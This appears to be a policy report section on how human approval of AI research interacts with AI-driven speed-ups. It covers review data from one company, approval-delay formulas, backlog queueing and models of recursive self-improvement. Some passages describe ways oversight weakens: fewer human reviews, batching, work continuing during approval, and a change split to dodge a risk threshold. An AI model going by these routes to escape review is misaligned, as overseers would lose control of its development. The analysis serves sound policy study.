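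These reviews apply to a research project, not to each version of a model. If a company produced a new version every two months and none was judged to change the risk significantly, a check every six months would coincide with only one version in three. The deciding committee may also belong to the company. China therefore requires some human approval during development, but much less than the 2024 Beijing statement proposed for self-improving AI.

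## How much time approval takes, and what that does to the speed of AI research

If AI speeds up research but people still take as long as before to approve it, approval takes up a growing share of each development cycle. No American law requires such approvals for frontier models, so nobody can measure the delay directly. The closest evidence comes from companies where AI already does much of the work and people still have to review it.

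### How much of the work people still do

Anthropic rates its research and development on Epoch AI's scale. Claude "leads" only 26% of the work, but as of August 2026 AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it, according to Bodkin and colleagues. OpenAI publishes figures on how often people have to intervene in its agents' research tasks, broken down by task length.

Both companies are reporting on themselves, and neither has said what level of automation would make it slow down. OpenAI's intervention figures also don't distinguish a person who understood the agent's code from one who saw it fail and asked for another attempt.

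Estimates of how much AI speeds up the work vary widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several. Technical workers surveyed by METR put their productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic's staff put theirs at about 4 times, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that doesn't mean they made progress eight times as fast.

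Companies are already moving away from checking each step. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, says Anthropic is at the third of his stages of AI adoption and "pushing toward" the fourth. In that stage, AI starts most of the agents, hundreds or thousands of them run at once, and people step in only when something looks wrong. Anthropic has also predicted that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if its staff cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

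### What happened to review when one company doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes that developers submit for review and that are then added to the main code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compares the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

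The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers submitted an average of 44.3 pull requests each in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. AI probably caused only part of the increase. The researchers' main estimate is that AI made a developer about 1.5 times as productive on this measure, but the size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using it.

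Review did not keep up. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by giving more of the work to automated reviewers:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---:|---:|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
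| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These percentages understate the growth in unreviewed code, because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests before the increase, there were about 310 by the end. The number with no human review rose roughly ninefold, from 11 to 99.

The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many without comment. This suggests reviewers had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention to give. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same developer.

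The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. That is some evidence that lighter review did little immediate harm, but He and colleagues point out that many defects and incidents don't lead to a reversal. Reversals would be an even weaker measure at a frontier AI company, where a harmful change to training data might cause no visible fault until much later.

The company sells business software and gave its developers unlimited use of AI tools, so it may not be typical. But open-source AI projects show signs of the same problem. Bodkin and colleagues looked separately at 42 accounts that used automation to submit very large numbers of changes. People reviewed about half of the changes from such accounts in early 2024 and less than 30% in the latest data, although the fall was smaller among projects that were active throughout.

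AI reviewers may not solve the problem. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI to review code did not find it easier to keep up with the volume, though they said it improved quality and speed. Developers with the most to review may also be the most likely to use AI reviewers, which would hide some of the benefit.

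### How approval limits the speed-up

Suppose a development cycle consists of *W* days of work followed by *h* days of approval. If AI makes the work *s* times as fast but approval takes as long as before, the cycle shrinks from *W* + *h* days to *W*/*s* + *h* days. The overall speed-up is:

speed-up = (*W* + *h*) ÷ (*W*/*s* + *h*).

If a research cycle takes 60 days of work and 14 days of approval, AI that does the work ten times as fast cuts the cycle from 74 days to 20, so the whole cycle is only 3.7 times as fast. Approval's share of the cycle rises from 19% to 70%. Even if AI did the work instantly, approval would still take 14 days, which limits the speed-up to about 5.3 times (74 ÷ 14).

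The table gives the speed-up for other approval times, again assuming 60 days of work. The 60-day row is close to Beijing's average filing time for AI services, and the 112-day row uses the FDA's target average for clearing ordinary medical devices.

| Approval time | Work 2 times as fast | Work 10 times as fast | Work 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 day | 2.0 | 8.7 | 38 | 61 |
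| 14 days | 1.7 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 60 days | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 112 days | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

These figures assume that the company already had the approval step before AI sped up the work. If a new law added the step, each cycle would take 20 days instead of 6, and the speed-up would fall from 10 times to 3 times (60 ÷ 20).

The same rule therefore slows research by a larger proportion as AI improves. Adding 14 days makes a 60-day cycle 23% longer, but it makes a 6-day cycle more than three times as long. A company will have a stronger reason to resist or hurry approval when AI is doing more of the research.

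Approval matters less if something else is also slowing the research. Suppose 30 of the 60 days of work are experiments that have to wait for chips, and AI shortens only the other 30 days, to 3. With 14 days for approval, the cycle takes 3 + 30 + 14 = 47 days. Removing approval would shorten it by 30%, compared with 70% in the main example. Siting rules could cause such waits by making computing power scarcer. If both kinds of rule were in force, their delays would overlap if the experiments could run during the review, and add up otherwise.

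The formula counts only cycles, so progress could speed up by more than 3.7 times if AI also makes each new model a bigger improvement on the last. Approval could also save some time by catching mistakes early. But a company that loses only 6 days when a cycle fails has little commercial reason to spend 14 days preventing the failure, even if the mistake could cause serious harm outside the company.

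### Ways to shorten the wait

Companies or regulators could arrange approvals so that they cause less delay. These examples all start from the 74-day cycle and assume that AI does the work ten times as fast:

| Arrangement | Average days per cycle | Speed-up |
|---|---:|---:|
| Every cycle waits for a 14-day approval | 20 | 3.7 |
| Two teams each do half of the checks at the same time | 13 | 5.7 |
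| Work on the next cycle continues during approval, with one review team | 14 | 5.3 |
| The same, with three review teams | 6 | 12.3 |
| One 14-day approval covers four cycles | 9.5 | 7.8 |
| Only one cycle in five needs approval | 8.8 | 8.4 |

Splitting the checks between two teams is the least risky of these changes, because nothing goes ahead before a decision. It works only if neither check depends on the other. One team can test a model's ability to break into computers while another reads the training records, but nobody can judge the test results before the tests are finished.

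Letting work continue during approval saves more time. With three review teams, the company can finish a cycle every 6 days, and approval no longer slows it. The speed-up exceeds 10 because the company also avoids the 14 days of waiting in the original cycle. But by the time the reviewers decide on one model, the company has used it to complete two more cycles. If they reject it, the company must discard that work, which puts pressure on them to approve. This arrangement would also break a rule that people must approve a model before it helps build the next one.

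Batching has a similar weakness, since the first three cycles in a batch of four go ahead unapproved. The saving also depends on the review still taking 14 days while covering four times as much work. If reviewers need four times as long, the average returns to 20 days per cycle. If they take no longer, they will probably look at each change less closely.

A risk threshold uses reviewers' time best if the company can reliably tell which cycles are dangerous. However, a company might divide a risky change into several parts that each fall below the threshold. The 8.8-day average is misleading for frontier research. If every leading model exceeds the threshold, each one still takes 20 days, and the threshold saves time only on less capable models.

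### When requests outnumber reviewers

So far *h* has been a fixed number of days. If requests arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, the wait keeps growing.

Suppose five reviewers can each check four changes a day, and researchers submit 20 changes a day. The reviewers can just keep up. If AI doubles submissions to 40 a day, the backlog grows by 20 changes a day. After 60 working days it reaches 1,200, and a new change waits 60 working days for review.

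Long waits can start even before reviewers reach their limit, because requests arrive irregularly and some take longer than others. In the simplest standard model of a queue, with one reviewer who needs an average of one day per request, the average time from request to decision is:

1 day ÷ (1 − share of the reviewer's time in use).

That gives two days when the reviewer is busy half the time, ten days at 90% and 20 days at 95%. An approval system therefore needs spare capacity to be quick, but a company or agency that wants to save money may see that capacity as waste.

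A company can deal with a backlog by hiring reviewers, submitting fewer changes or spending less time on each one. Five reviewers working eight-hour days have two hours for each change if there are 20 a day, one hour if there are 40, and 12 minutes if there are 200. The business-software company mostly reduced the time spent on each change, and it also used automation. Its formal review process remained, so a rule based only on how long approval took, or whether someone had clicked "approve", would have missed most of the difference in how changes were reviewed.

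A public agency cannot so easily make its reviews less thorough if a law specifies what they must cover, so it would be more likely to let the wait grow. Legislators could prevent this by setting a deadline after which a model is approved automatically, as Texas did for some reviews of power supply to data centres. But an understaffed agency would then approve models it had not examined.

### Why approval before release leaves research untouched

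A rule that requires approval only before public release adds no time to a company's internal development cycle. While an agency spends 14 days reviewing a model, a company with 6-day cycles can use that model to complete two more cycles and start a third. If the review takes 112 days, the company can complete 18. By the time the agency decided whether the public could use the model, the company would have long since replaced it.

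Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic used Mythos internally before releasing it to the public, and that OpenAI did the same with GPT-6 Astra. A longer release review could therefore widen the gap between what the public knows about AI and what companies can do with it.

A sign-off before each major training run would come earlier but would still not cover most of the research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on the final training runs for its models. The rest went on experiments, where AI researchers would try out their ideas.

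Rules on releasing models can slow research indirectly by delaying revenue that would have paid for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues say even minor obstacles to release would have this effect if progress continues to depend on more computing power. The effect may be small at first, because AI companies still get most of their money from investors.

A direct alternative is a compulsory delay before a company may use a new model for AI research. Bodkin and colleagues mention such a proposal by Eli Lifland and others, which would also limit the computing power available for research into more capable AI. In the formula, the delay would count as part of *h*. It would be predictable, and companies would not have to queue for review, but it would make a model safer only if someone used the time to test it.

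### Delay in models of recursive self-improvement

The formula assumes that AI speeds up the work by a fixed amount. In recursive self-improvement, each new model would speed up the work further, so a delay could have a larger effect. Three papers from 2026 model this process under different assumptions.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, focuses on the "generation time", the time an improvement takes to go once around the loop. He treats progress as a series of separate steps and asks whether it could, in theory, become infinite in a finite time. That can happen only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. A fixed approval period prevents this, because no cycle can be shorter than the approval.

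An example that Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows how much a delay can matter. In it, AIs that do research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after takes six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into the first four years, which is impossible in practice but useful as an extreme case.

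Now add an approval after each doubling. With a 14-day approval, the total time for *n* doublings is:

4 × (1 − 1/2^*n*) + (14/365) × *n* years.

With the shorter approval time, 26 doublings still fit into the first five years, making computers about 67 million times as fast. With a six-month approval, only three doublings fit into five years, making them eight times as fast. Both rules prevent theoretically infinite growth, but only the six-month approval keeps growth to a pace that people could follow.

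Ord makes the same point about more realistic cases. If AI made research ten times as fast and never accelerated it further, each year would still bring ten years of progress. Even the 3.7-fold speed-up in the main example would bring almost four years of progress every year. Ord suggests that frontier companies could be required to report their generation times, which would also let outsiders see whether approval's share of the cycle was growing or shrinking.

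Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds a delay into the loop itself. His model compares two forces. Better AI makes later research more productive, but further improvements also become harder to find. He combines them in a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

reproduction number = *χ* × *a* ÷ *σ*.

Here *a* is how strongly better AI raises research productivity, *χ* is the share of that gain that survives testing and reaches the next system, and *σ* is how quickly new improvements become harder to find. If the result is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle, and if it is below 1, the effect fades.

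The reproduction number does not depend on the approval delay, so slower approval limits how fast improvements build on each other but cannot by itself stop them from doing so. When research is very fast, an improvement's effect can grow at most by a factor equal to that number each time around the loop. If the number is 2, the effect can double every 6 days without approval and every 20 days with a 14-day approval.

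Refusing changes, unlike delaying them, lowers *χ*, the share of the potential gain that reaches the next system. Suppose *a* ÷ *σ* is 2 and *χ* is 80%. The reproduction number is then 1.6, and improvements build on each other. If reviewers reject so much that *χ* drops to 40%, the reproduction number falls to 0.8 and the effect fades. Reviewers can therefore end the process by rejecting enough changes, but they only slow it down if they eventually approve everything. A permanent backlog could have the same effect as refusal, since some improvements would never reach the next system.

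Controls at one company may not be enough to prevent acceleration, because in Burtsev's model improvements can spread between companies through shared software, publications and staff. If two companies each have an internal reproduction number of 0.6 and get an equally strong effect from each other's work, the combined number is 1.2, so they would accelerate together even though neither would alone. Burtsev has no direct measurements of *χ*, *a* or *σ*, so his model can help compare kinds of rule but cannot predict when acceleration would begin.

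Cunningham and colleagues try to measure how close the loop is to sustaining itself. The model they apply to real data combines people, AI and computing power into a single measure of research effort. They use it to examine whether progress would accelerate without any growth in staff or computing power. They measure AI's abilities in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, and estimate that a one-point improvement would have to make research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself.

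Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%. It spreads the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8:

ln(4) ÷ 16 ≈ 0.09.

Since the staff probably overestimated their gain, the true average is likely lower. But the effect of each extra point seems to be growing, so Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

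They do not model approval separately, but they say a shortage of human labour could weaken the loop. The approval formula gives a rough estimate of how much. If AI makes the 60 days of work four times as fast and approval still takes 14 days, the overall speed-up is 74 ÷ 29 ≈ 2.6. Spread over the same 16 points, that is about 6% per point instead of 9%.

Approval would weaken the loop more as AI improved. Once AI does the work ten times as fast, the work takes only 6 of the cycle's 20 days, so a small further speed-up in the work has only 30% of its full effect on the cycle. AI would then need to speed up the work by roughly 50% per point, rather than 15%, to reach the threshold.

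This result seems to conflict with Burtsev's, in which delay never changes whether the loop accelerates. But Burtsev assumes that other research continues while an improvement is on its way to the next system, as when a company works on its next model during a review. The approval formula is based on the assumption that research stops during the wait. Delay can therefore change whether the loop accelerates, but only if the company has to stop its research while it waits.
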